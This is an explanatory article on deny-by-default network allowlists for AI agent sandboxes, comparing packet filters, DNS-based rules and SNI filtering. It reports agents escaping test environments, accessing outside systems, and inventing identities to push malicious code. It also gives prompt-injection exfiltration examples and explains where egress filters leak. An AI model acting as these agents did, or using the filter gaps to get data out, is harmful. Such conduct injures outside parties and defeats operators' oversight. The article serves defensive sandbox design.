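# Denial by default and named-destination allowlists for AI sandboxes

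## Outbound traffic from an AI sandbox and its risks

An AI sandbox is a computing environment where an AI system's commands and programs run with limits on which files they can read or change and which other computers they can contact. Sandboxes matter most for agents, which are AI models that carry out a task by running commands and using tools in several steps. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as wholly untrusted and argue that the limits around it should hold even when someone has manipulated it.

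Egress is traffic that starts inside a sandbox and goes out. A network policy is the set of rules for which egress is allowed.

An agent that writes software can rarely work offline. Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code published by other people, and the agent has to download these packages before it can run or test the programs. It may also need to read documentation or exchange files with a code host such as GitHub. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a preset list of 71 domains for "common dependencies". The list includes package registries for Python, JavaScript, Rust and Ruby, as well as domains for several Linux distributions, GitHub, Google and Microsoft.

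Some sandboxes also need a route to the model. Many agents use a model that runs on its maker's servers, so if the program that drives the agent runs inside the sandbox, it has to contact the model's service at every step. The sandbox doesn't need this route if the model runs locally or if only the agent's commands run inside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the second arrangement in a sandbox for the command-line tool of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

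### One package installation, step by step

Suppose an agent installs beautifulsoup4, a Python package for extracting text from web pages, from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. An observer can watch the traffic between the sandbox and the internet but has no keys to decrypt it. A simple firewall has the same information as this observer, so it cannot base a decision on anything the observer cannot see.

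The installer identifies the registry by its name, pypi.org, but the internet delivers traffic to numeric IP addresses. The first thing to leave the sandbox is therefore a Domain Name System (DNS) query to look up the address. The query goes to a server called a recursive resolver. Unless the resolver has stored the answer from an earlier query, it queries the root servers, then the servers for .org, then those for pypi.org. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) points out that the query contains the full name and that the resolver sees nearly all of a machine's lookups. In 2021 almost all of this traffic was unencrypted, though encrypted forms were spreading. Encryption hides the name from an observer on the network but not from the resolver. Because lookups can themselves carry data out of the sandbox, even before any connection to PyPI exists, NVIDIA's AI red team recommends limiting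 them to designated resolvers in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*.

Next, the installer connects to the returned IP address. The observer can see that address, which was once often enough to identify the service the sandbox was contacting. Huitema explains in *Issues and Requirements for Server Name Identification (SNI) Encryption in TLS* that this is often no longer true, because several services can share one server, and content delivery networks, which serve other organisations' sites from their own machines, put many sites behind relatively few addresses. A rule that permits one address may therefore allow connections to many services its author did not intend to permit.

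This sharing also creates a problem for the server, which needs the name of the requested site before it can present the right certificate. In Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, the client normally sends that name in readable text in the first message of the handshake, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The field dates from 2003 and was designed to help with hosting, but firewall makers soon found that they could filter on it. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, which carries the same name, so the SNI is now the clearest sign of where a connection is going.

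A newer standard can also hide the site's name. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes a handshake in which the client encrypts its real opening message and places it inside an outer one with innocuous values. An observer can then tell which provider the client is contacting, but not which site behind that provider. The method works only if the provider has published a key for it, and an unencrypted DNS query would still reveal the site's name.

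The installer sends its request only after the handshake. PyPI's *Index API* documents this request as `GET /simple/beautifulsoup4/`. GET is the method, which specifies the action (GET fetches something, POST sends something), and the rest is the path, which identifies the item. The whole request is encrypted. *Introduction to HTTPS*, a US government guide, says that encryption covers the path, query string and body for every method, while the domain and IP address can remain visible. Indirect signs such as timing and size also remain visible. An observer of traffic to a code host can therefore only guess from the amount of data whether it is a download or an upload. A policy that limits methods or paths needs a component that can read the request unencrypted.

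When an installer requests a package from PyPI, it receives a page of links to files on a second host, files.pythonhosted.org, and must connect to that host to download one. An allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) that named only pypi.org would let the agent find the package but not download it. Each link may also include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, which the installer must check against the file it receives. A match shows that the file is the one the registry listed, but the code may still be unsafe to run.

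### Four risks and three causes

If the policy lets a sandbox contact any address at all, four things can go wrong:

- Data can leave. In OpenAI's example, a bug report tells the agent to run a script, and the script sends the project's latest commit message to an attacker's server.
- Hostile code or instructions can arrive, for instance in the README file of a package that the agent has just downloaded.
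- The agent can harm outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.
- An agent under test can fetch the answers. If the test is to repair a bug in a public project, the maintainers' own repair may be a download away.

Security engineers call the first of these exfiltration. Losing a commit message is harmless, but NVIDIA's red team notes that developers' machines often hold passwords for online services, keys to other computers and confidential source code, sometimes in the folder where the agent is working. The red team considers remote access the most direct threat. Hostile code inside the sandbox opens a connection to an attacker, who can then explore the machine by hand. This combines the first two risks and needs only one outgoing connection.

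In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The episode is a less clear case of the fourth risk than it first seemed. Willison (2026) read it as an attempt to get the test solutions, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. On either reading, the episode harmed an outside system and the test result would no longer measure what its designers intended.

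The same outgoing request can have different causes. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. OpenAI's bug report is an example.

Risky outbound traffic can also come from the agent's own pursuit of its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that composed a command to post a script on GitHub Gist, a code-sharing service, so that it could share the script for debugging. The agent was trying to help and had not been attacked, but the user might well have considered the script confidential. Anthropic calls such behavior overeager.

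The remaining cause is error, by either an agent or people. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026) reports that, in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the public internet. Staff or contractors need not have given the models any bad instruction. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, so the error gave internet access to models that had been told to break in. Willison quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, four of which affected the same organisation. That rate is very low, but the count depends on what Anthropic's review was able to find.

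Anthropic's account of auto mode also includes the risk of a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, though the company was not seeing this in practice at the time. Its network traffic would resemble that of an overeager agent, since in both cases the agent acts without an outsider's prompting.

Opinions differ on which cause deserves the most attention. NVIDIA's red team names prompt injection as the primary threat. Anthropic tuned the classifier in auto mode, a model that screens the agent's actions, for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because its internal testing had produced examples of both. These positions are compatible, since red teams study what an attacker could do, while incident logs record what has already gone wrong among a company's own staff.

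Blocking a connection stops it whatever the cause, but the cause affects where the traffic is likely to go. A thief needs to send the data somewhere they can collect it, which is often an obscure server that no allowlist would name. An overeager agent may pick a popular service, and allowlists tend to include popular services.

### Why network limits need file limits

In October 2025 Anthropic argued that a sandbox needs both network isolation and file isolation, because neither works without the other. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files, such as SSH keys for other machines. Without file isolation, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain the network access that the policy denied.

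Every computer has files that programs outside the sandbox later read as settings or run as commands, and an agent that can write to those files can cause actions that the network policy does not cover. NVIDIA's red team accordingly makes three controls mandatory: limits on egress, a block on writing outside the agent's working folder, and a block on writing to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the working folder. This ranking makes sense in light of Anthropic's argument, because a secret the agent has read does limited damage while it cannot be sent out, but a file the agent has written may remove the egress limit itself.

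Operators can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the credentials for the code host stay outside. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a server that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. The proxy checks the request and attaches the real credential before passing it on.

With both kinds of isolation, an agent can still change files in its working folder and contact the approved servers. Anthropic's conclusion that even a successful prompt injection is then "fully isolated" is therefore too strong as a general statement. Pirch and colleagues say more carefully that a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant effect has to pass through it.

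### The four parts of a network policy

A network policy has four parts, but product descriptions often cover only one or two of them. The default rule determines what happens to traffic that no specific rule covers. Under denial by default, the policy blocks everything it does not expressly permit. The exceptions are the specific rules that depart from the default. When the default is denial, the list of permitted destinations is called the allowlist.

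The enforcement point is the component outside the agent's control that allows or blocks a connection. In Claude Code's sandbox, this is a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. An instruction to the agent to avoid certain sites is not an enforcement point, because it works only if the model follows it, and Pirch and colleagues observe that later text can override such guidance.

The last part is who may change the list. Claude Code's proxy prompts the user to confirm each newly requested domain, so the user decides. NVIDIA's red team recommends that companies set some prohibitions that local users cannot override. Neither arrangement offers much protection if the agent can edit the file that contains the list, which is another reason to limit which files the agent can write to.

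A sandbox can deny outbound traffic by default without having an allowlist. In Codex's cloud service, according to OpenAI's documentation, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent then runs with internet access off unless the user has enabled it. Under that default, the agent's internet access is blocked without exception, so there is no allowlist to write or maintain.

When the network is open, a list of recommended sites can be confused with an allowlist. A user who enables internet access in Codex can choose among preset allowlists, including "All (unrestricted)", which permits every domain. OpenAI also advises users to point Codex only to trusted resources. Someone who picks the unrestricted setting and gives the agent a list of recommended sites has followed that advice, but the list is not an allowlist in the strict sense. Connections are still permitted by default,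 so the agent can reach sites that aren't on the list as easily as those that are.

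## Denial by default and the argument for it

Denial by default began as a rule about which users could open files on shared computers, and engineers later applied it to network traffic. The original reasons for it still make up most of the case for using it in AI sandboxes, though some are weaker for outbound traffic than for stored files.

### From shared files to network traffic

Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, let many people store files and run programs on the same computer. Each file had a list of permitted users, and the system refused anyone who did not match an entry. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists five design principles from the project, the first of which is to base protection on "permission rather than exclusion".

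He gave three reasons for denying access by default. First, a cautious designer should have to justify granting access rather than refusing it. Second, people will give some objects in a large system too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer. Third, a mistake in a system that lists who is permitted usually causes a wrong refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a system that lists who is excluded usually lets someone in, which may go unnoticed.

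In 1975 Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed the rule as "fail-safe defaults", one of eight principles for secure systems. They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Massacci reprints their wording in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* and notes that Smith renamed the principle "deny by default" in a 2012 revision.

Multics did not follow the rule everywhere. A file's owner could give access to everyone in a project except one named person, which amounts to a denylist (a list of forbidden parties, with everyone else permitted). Saltzer admitted in a footnote that this broke his own principle, but he had kept the feature because the alternative was to list every other member of the project by name.

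The internet's original design let any machine send traffic to any other by default. *Off by Default!* (Ballani, Chawathe and colleagues, 2005) proposed denying traffic by default. Routers would forward a packet only if the receiving machine had declared that it wanted traffic from the sender. One worry was that routers could not keep track of so many declarations. In a simulation that gave each network a modest amount of memory for declarations, routers still dropped more than 80% of unwanted packets in the core of the internet, well before they reached their targets. A machine that wanted to start receiving traffic would have waited about 36 seconds on average for its declaration to spread. The team called these results an initial sanity check.

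However, their proposal would do little for a sandbox because it protects the machine receiving traffic. A machine that is "off" can still send requests and get replies, and a thief would set their own server to accept traffic from everyone. An agent on such a network could send stolen data out as easily as it can on today's internet.

Company networks had a similar history. Casado, Garfinkel and colleagues complained in *SANE* that administrators were trying to add access control to an otherwise permissive architecture, and that the resulting networks were inflexible and fragile.

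The rule explicitly covers outbound traffic in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST (*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, 2020). The current text of measure SC-7(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, tells organisations to deny inbound and outbound network traffic by default and allow it by exception, so that only "essential and approved" connections get through. An organisation can apply this at its managed interfaces, the boundary points where it controls traffic, or to particular systems it selects. The older version, in csf.tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, mentioned only managed interfaces. The newer wording suits AI sandboxes better, because an organisation can select the sandbox even if the rest of its network is more open.

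NIST includes SC-7(5) in its baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, but not in its baseline for low-impact systems. The same rule appears as requirement 3.13.6 in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, a copy of NIST's requirements for outside organisations that handle sensitive government information. This shows that denial by default is now ordinary advice, but neither text includes a measurement of how much harm it prevents.

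### What each kind of list gets wrong

The argument has four premises when applied to a sandbox. Nobody can list every harmful destination. New ones keep appearing after someone has written a list. People notice when a policy wrongly blocks a destination, but not when it wrongly leaves one open. A blocked connection leaves the system in a safe state.

Comparing two sets of destinations shows why the argument needs these premises. Let N be the set of destinations that the sandbox's tasks need, and H the set of harmful destinations, where a connection could lead to stolen data, hostile code, damage to an outside system or a spoiled test. A destination can be in both sets. For example, a code host may hold a package the agent needs and also accept uploads from anyone.

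If the operator uses a denylist D, every destination outside D is open, including any member of the set H of harmful destinations that is not in D (H \ D). The policy blocks a needed destination only if it is in D.

If the operator uses an allowlist A, only the destinations in A are open. The harmful destinations that remain open are A ∩ H. The policy also blocks N \ A, the needed destinations that the operator left out.

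In a hypothetical network of 1,000 destinations, 20 are needed and 100 are harmful, including 2 that are both. One operator writes a denylist of 80 destinations that are harmful and not needed. Another writes an allowlist of 17 needed destinations, including the 2 that are also harmful. The table compares these lists with the ones the operators could write if they knew which destinations were needed and which were harmful, and wanted every needed one to work.

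| Policy | Open destinations | Harmful ones left open | Needed ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 80 | 920 | 20 | 0 |
| Allowlist of 17 | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Perfect denylist of 98 | 902 | 2 | 0 |
| Perfect allowlist of 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

If the operator had perfect knowledge, the two defaults would produce the same errors. Both would leave the two shared destinations open and block nothing that the tasks need. The argument for denial by default therefore depends on the operator's knowledge being incomplete.

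Suppose that 50 new harmful sites and 5 new needed ones appear, and neither operator updates their list. The denylist still blocks no needed sites, but it becomes less safe because it now leaves 70 harmful ones open. The allowlist still leaves only 2 harmful sites open, but it becomes less useful because it now blocks 8 needed ones.

An allowlist also limits how many harmful destinations can be open. A list with 17 entries can open at most 17, however many harmful sites exist. A denylist sets no such limit, because it leaves at least |H| − |D| harmful sites open, where H is the set of harmful sites and D is the set of denied ones. This number grows whenever harmful sites appear faster than the operator can list them.

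Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on these counts. In the original example, the allowlist leaves 18 fewer harmful sites open but blocks 3 more needed ones. If harms simply add up, the allowlist is better unless blocking a needed site does more than six times as much harm as leaving a harmful one open. That is unlikely for a sandbox containing company source code, but in a classroom exercise with nothing secret in it, blocking a needed site could easily be the worse mistake.

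Cutting the number of harmful sites from 20 to 2 does not make theft ten times less likely, because a thief needs only one route. It helps if the remaining 2 are harder to exploit than the 18 removed.

### Can anyone list the harmful destinations?

An operator can list the destinations a task needs by running the task and recording the connections it makes. The operator can't compile a list of harmful destinations this way, and instead has to imagine everything that could go wrong. Massacci quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's remark that preventing all unauthorised use is "a negative kind of requirement".

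The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had left internet access on, both to let the agents download tools and to match what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI, which made one of the models involved, gives the same account of the set-up.

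In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in a single run. By this count, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond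 the intended task.

The episode still supports the premise that nobody can list every harmful destination. AISI expected its agents to use their access to fetch tools but did not anticipate that they would also use it to target people. Anyone writing a denylist before the runs would have had to block destinations for behaviour they had not imagined.

AISI's exercise is weaker evidence for allowlists. Much of the activity took place on GitHub, which is on many allowlists for software work, so a list that included GitHub might have left the same route open. The exercise compared two test ranges, and AISI reports no runs with internet access off. A network with no way out would have prevented every action on the live internet for as long as it held. The data aren't enough to determine how many of the 19 actions a typical allowlist would have stopped, or how many tasks would have failed without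 open access.

AISI has since changed its default. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and that staff must now justify any decision to grant internet access. Saltzer's first reason for the principle was similar, that the designer should have to argue for access.

An operator can sometimes list nearly all the harmful destinations. If the only worry is that an agent under test will look up the official fix for a bug, the operator knows where the fix is and can block that address. But if the project is public, other people may have copied it to addresses the operator doesn't know about.

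### New destinations

Anyone can register a new domain name within minutes, so a denylist is always somewhat out of date. Suppose two harmful sites appear each day and the operator takes five days to find and list each one. About ten will be reachable from the sandbox at any moment. An allowlist blocks a new site from the start, even if nobody knows the site exists.

Changes to the internet cause problems for allowlists as well as blocklists. A package registry may move its files to a new host, for example, and an allowlist will then block downloads that worked the day before.

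An allowlist is usually easier to keep current than a blocklist. When a package registry moves to a new host, its owners want users to find it, so they document the change or send the installer a link, as PyPI does. Someone who sets up a server to receive stolen data has good reason to keep it off blocklists.

### Which mistakes people notice

Saltzer's claim that people notice wrong refusals fits a system like Multics, because the person who was refused access usually wanted the file themselves and could complain.

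In a sandbox, the refusal goes to an agent, which may report it but may also try another source, use an older package or finish the task badly without mentioning the problem. The operator then sees a completed task and has no reason to suspect the allowlist. Wrong refusals are therefore easy to notice only if the enforcement point reports them to a person. Claude Code's proxy does this by asking the user about each new domain, and a log can also do it if somebody reads it.

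The other half of the claim, that wrongly open destinations go unnoticed, fits the AISI episode fairly well. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring traffic can therefore reveal an opening, but in this case it took three days. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

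The same asymmetry is a problem within an allowlist. A missing entry makes a task fail, so someone may ask for it, but an unnecessary entry causes no failure that would prompt anyone to ask for its removal. Allowlists therefore tend to grow, and each unnecessary entry is a destination left open by mistake. NIST addresses this in SC-7, the broader control that includes SC-7(5). The text at Open Security Architecture requires an organisation to record the need for each exception and how long that need will last, review the exceptions regularly, and remove those that no longer have a clear purpose.

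People can also react badly to refusals that they do notice. Saltzer warned that if one administrator had to make too many decisions, users would get into the habit of bypassing the administrator, perhaps weakening protection. His remedy was to give users some control over their own settings. Similarly, a developer tired of a sandbox's refusals may switch to an unrestricted setting, which allows more access than a slightly longer allowlist would have.

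### When denial is not safe

Massacci accepts that denial was a safe default for the systems Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but argues that they tacitly assumed the purpose of a computer system is the use of information. If Alice can read some records, asks for more and is refused, she still has the records she started with, so the refusal has not made anything worse.

The reasoning can fail when software controls physical things. Massacci's examples include a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta. An attack cut the heaters off from the server they reported to, and they restarted to try to reconnect. Because the attack continued, they kept restarting until the heating shut down. Residents spent a week in the cold before people fixed the system by hand. Massacci also discusses the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max, in which faulty sensors caused the anti-stall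 software to push the aircraft down while the pilots tried to override it. In both cases the software was in a state that its design treated as acceptable, but the people who depended on it had lost control.

Massacci's point applies to some of the traffic that a sandbox sends, although neither example involves an allowlist. If the policy blocks security updates, the sandbox keeps running software with known flaws, possibly including one in the isolation itself. If it blocks log delivery, the operator loses the record of what the agent did and may also lose the record of refusals, without which wrong refusals are harder to notice.

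The operator can add the update server and the log server to the allowlist, since both are known in advance and denial by default has always allowed for exceptions. But an exception for logs also gives the agent somewhere to send data.

A better reply is to design the sandbox so that its safety doesn't depend on an outgoing connection. NIST calls this principle self-reliant trustworthiness. A system that needs a connection to remain trustworthy is vulnerable to losing that connection. The operator can install updates before the agent starts and replace the sandbox regularly instead of updating it while it runs. The operator can also record activity from outside, so the logs never have to cross the sandbox's own network. These measures suit a sandbox that exists for an hour better than one that runs for months.

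Denial by default can cause problems when it interrupts an agent that is changing something outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one service to another and needs a third, unlisted service to finish. Refusing the connection protects the third service but may leave half the records in each of the other two. The risk is greater if the agent is operating machinery. The operator of such a task has to decide in advance what a safe stop looks like. Massacci notes that a US government catalogue of security measures for control systems tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but gives no guidance on how to choose.

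The safety of denial therefore depends on the task. A coding agent that cannot reach an unfamiliar website usually loses some time, and its operator can add the site to the allowlist and run the task again. Denial is safe enough to be the default for most sandboxed software work.

### The value of an open network

An open network also has benefits that may not show up in a count of errors. Ballani and colleagues, who wanted to close the internet by default, described its openness as a great strength. Applications could communicate however suited them, and people credited this flexibility with the variety of applications the internet supports. To preserve it, Ballani and colleagues proposed restricting only the default. Each machine could change its declaration of what it accepted at any time, so a new application would need a new declaration but not a new network.

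An open network has a similar value for an agent, which can use it to find a library or documentation that its operator didn't know about. In the example above, an allowlist blocks 3 needed destinations, but that count is right only if the task's needs are fixed in advance. People use agents partly because an agent may find a better approach than the one its operator had in mind, and that approach may need a destination that nobody would have listed.

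AISI left internet access on because it wanted to know what the models could do under realistic conditions, and a test on a closed network might have underestimated their abilities. Even after the incident, AISI says it wants its new network controls to preserve the realism its evaluations need.

The objection is weaker for one sandbox than for the whole internet. Closing a sandbox by default mainly burdens its operator, who chose the restriction and can relax it for a particular task, whereas closing the internet by default would burden strangers, including people with new applications that nobody had yet thought to permit. The operator of an open sandbox also imposes part of the risk on others, such as the maintainer who had to deal with the malicious code in AISI's test and had not agreed to take part.

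The value of openness is a good reason to make exceptions easy to request, and sometimes to run a particular task with wider access. But most tasks don't need unfamiliar destinations, so openness doesn't justify making every sandbox open by default, which would require the operator to accept the risk for all of them.

### The end-to-end argument

The remaining objection is that the network may be the wrong place to decide which connections to allow. In 1984 Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published the end-to-end argument, which people often shorten to the advice to keep the network simple and put the intelligence in the machines at either end. This seems to favour leaving the decision to the agent, which has information about its task and its reason for contacting a site, while a firewall may have little more than the site's name.

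In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) reply that the short version misstates the argument. They read the original as saying that a function belongs at the endpoints if only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. For control of outbound traffic, the relevant endpoint is the agent. Enforcing the policy there would leave the agent to restrict itself, and a manipulated agent cannot be relied on to block its own leaks. They therefore conclude that an agent's reach should be "off by default", and that the agent should need explicit permission from a policy it does not control before it contacts a destination or sends data.

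This reply succeeds for the choice of destination. The enforcement point can apply the list without understanding the agent's reasons.

The group goes too far when it claims that outside control "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere". In the same paper, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. They propose adding checks that consider context, such as what the data is and what the user asked for. Some of that context has to come from the agent, and they admit that an attacker could manipulate it. The end-to-end argument therefore still applies in part to the content of a message. The paper also does not test its design, so its support for denial by default comes from reasoning rather than a measured reduction in harm.

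## How different mechanisms carry out the same rule

Operators enforce denial by default with mechanisms that range from a network with no outside connection to a proxy that decrypts every request. All of these mechanisms apply the same rule, blocking any outgoing request that doesn't match a listed exception. The mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the request they can read.

Let r be a request, v(r) the part of r that the enforcement point can read, and E the set of exceptions. The enforcement point allows r if v(r) matches an entry in E and blocks it otherwise. If two requests r₁ and r₂ have v(r₁) = v(r₂), it must therefore allow both or block both, no matter how carefully the operator writes E.

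Suppose a policy allows package downloads from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, and nothing else. An ordinary installation, like the earlier one of beautifulsoup4, makes one request to each host, and the policy should allow both. It should block an upload, such as a POST request that sends source code from the sandbox to pypi.org. The code would leave the sandbox even if PyPI rejected it. The policy should also block a request to a neighbour, meaning an unrelated site that shares an IP address with pypi.org.

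### No network, with packages loaded beforehand

The simplest mechanism allows no exceptions. On Linux, an operator can run the agent's commands in a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own network connections. If the operator leaves that namespace unconnected, the upload and the request to the neighbour both fail.

The package downloads fail too, so the operator has to do them before the agent starts. In an example from the cloud hosting company Vercel for its Sandbox product, the sandbox starts with an open network while it installs packages and copies in data. The operator then limits it to the AI model's service while the agent works, opens a route to a single storage location for the results, and finally sets the network to "deny-all". None of these changes requires a restart.

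The first phase of that example allows more network access than it needs to. Some installers run code from the packages they install, and in this phase that code has unrestricted network access. The operator could instead apply the two-host policy during installation and remove both hosts from the allowlist afterwards. This adds little work, since the operator already has to decide what to install.

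*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that sandboxes running agent-written code normally have no outside network access. A task that needs the internet has to go through an inspecting proxy and get human approval. The paper reports no measurements of how well this design works.

The main drawback of preloading is that an agent can't install a package if it discovers the need for it halfway through a task. Preloading is therefore better suited to repairing an existing project, whose dependencies are known, than to writing a new program.

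### Packet filters on IP addresses

A packet filter allows or blocks traffic based on the destination IP address, the protocol and the port, a number that identifies a service on the destination machine. To write the PyPI policy, the operator looks up the current addresses of both hosts and permits connections to them on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The sandbox also needs either a permitted DNS server or a local file that maps the two names to their addresses.

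An entry can cover a range of addresses, usually written in CIDR notation, where the number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed. An address in the older IPv4 format has 32 bits, so /32 means a single address and /8 means 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. Cilium is networking software for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An example in Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* permits 10.0.0.0/8 except for 10.96.0.0/12, which removes about a million addresses from the range.

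A packet filter blocks most of the internet, but it checks addresses and ports, not domain names. If it allows connections to pypi.org, it also allows connections to any other site at the same address and port. Vercel describes a modern internet in which "a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains". Removing the shared address from the allowlist would block pypi.org as well.

Shared IP addresses weaken one argument for allowlists, which is that a list with 17 entries opens at most 17 destinations. That limit holds only if each entry matches one destination. If 1,000 sites share each address, 17 IP entries could open 17,000 sites.

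The filter can't block the upload either, and it blocks legitimate downloads when a service moves to unlisted addresses. Cilium calls IP rules a last resort because they need stable addresses.

Address rules are more useful for the operator's own systems. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (2026), Brandon Tuttle of Vercel points out that they work across protocols and give control over fixed infrastructure and private networks. They suit a company database with its own permanent address, for example, because no other service shares that address. Packet filters also appear in products for coding agents. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a blog post from the vendor Formal, mentions an Anthropic template that runs Claude Code in a container behind a firewall with a list of permitted IP addresses.

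### Rules that follow DNS answers

Cilium can keep the address list up to date by watching DNS lookups. The operator writes a name, and Cilium turns it into IP rules as the sandbox runs:

1. The installer looks up pypi.org, and Cilium's DNS proxy intercepts the query.
2. The proxy checks the name against the list of permitted lookups, then either forwards the query to the DNS server or refuses it.
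3. When the answer comes back, Cilium adds the addresses in it to the permitted destinations.
4. The installer connects to one of those addresses, and the packet filter lets it through.

Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, and each Cilium policy selects the pods it applies to. Adapted from an example in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, the outbound part of the PyPI policy would have two rules:

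- The pod may open TCP connections on port 443 to `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. The operator writes each name on a `matchName` line under the heading `toFQDNs`.
- The pod may query the cluster's own DNS server on port 53, but only for those two names.

Once a policy with an egress section selects a pod, Cilium denies all outbound traffic from the pod that no rule allows, so the operator doesn't have to write a separate deny rule.

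Cilium's example and the sample policy in Podala Narasimha's paper both permit DNS lookups of any name. This is convenient, but lookups can carry data out, so a sandbox is safer with a shorter list of permitted names.

These rules keep working when a site's address changes, but they can't distinguish between sites that share an address. According to Cilium, they have all the limitations of IP rules because they are converted into IP rules. Once the installer has looked up pypi.org, the filter permits connections to that address, whichever site they are for. Refusing to look up the name of another site at the same address makes an accidental connection to it unlikely, but the filter would still allow one.

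In a test in Cilium's documentation, a pod could reach api.github.com, the only name on its allowlist, but its connection to support.github.com timed out after five seconds. The second connection would have succeeded if both names had resolved to the same IP address.

The mechanism also relies on trustworthy DNS servers, because their answers determine which addresses it opens. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* recommends intercepting only queries to the cluster's own DNS service, since less trusted servers could influence the addresses Cilium learns.

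Restricting DNS lookups can break ordinary programs. Many pods first look up a name with the cluster's internal suffix attached. If the proxy refuses that longer name, some common container images treat the whole lookup as failed and never try the plain name, such as pypi.org. Cilium has a setting that returns "no such name" instead of "refused", so the program tries the next form of the name. Programs that connect to a fixed address without a lookup also fail, because Cilium learns the address from the lookup's answer.

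Not every Kubernetes service supports rules of this kind. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's standard network policies cannot filter by name, so operators need to add Cilium or a proxy. Microsoft offers name filtering as a paid add-on and warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name, which is also Cilium's default limit.

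### Filtering on the server name in the handshake

A filter that reads the start of the TLS handshake can distinguish sites that share an IP address. Vercel's firewall works this way. It runs on the host machine, outside the small virtual machine that contains the sandbox, so code inside can't change it. Linux redirects the sandbox's DNS queries and outgoing connections over TCP, the protocol under most web traffic, to the firewall. For each encrypted connection, the firewall reads the requested site name from the SNI field and checks it against the permitted names. It also checks the destination address against any IP rules. If both checks pass, it opens the connection and relays the traffic without decrypting it.

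The PyPI policy is short in this form:

```
allow: ['pypi.org', 'files.pythonhosted.org']
```

A new Vercel sandbox has an open network until an operator supplies such a list, and the firewall then denies everything not on it. The filter allows both downloads, and it blocks the neighbour, which has a different name. It can't block the upload, because the upload has the same visible name as a download.

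Programs need no special settings, because the redirection happens at a lower layer of the system. Vercel chose redirection partly because the usual alternative, an HTTP proxy, breaks programs that use other protocols, such as those of the databases Redis and Postgres. Traffic without TLS has no server name to read, so Vercel provides IP rules for it.

Encrypted Client Hello can leave a handshake filter with only an outer name to check, and many sites behind one provider may share that name. Vercel's claim that filtering on the handshake "covers all relevant cases" because nearly all traffic now uses TLS is therefore too strong. If pypi.org and its neighbour shared an outer name, leaving it off the allowlist would block both sites and make the installation fail. Adding it would open both, which is the same problem that a packet filter has with shared addresses.

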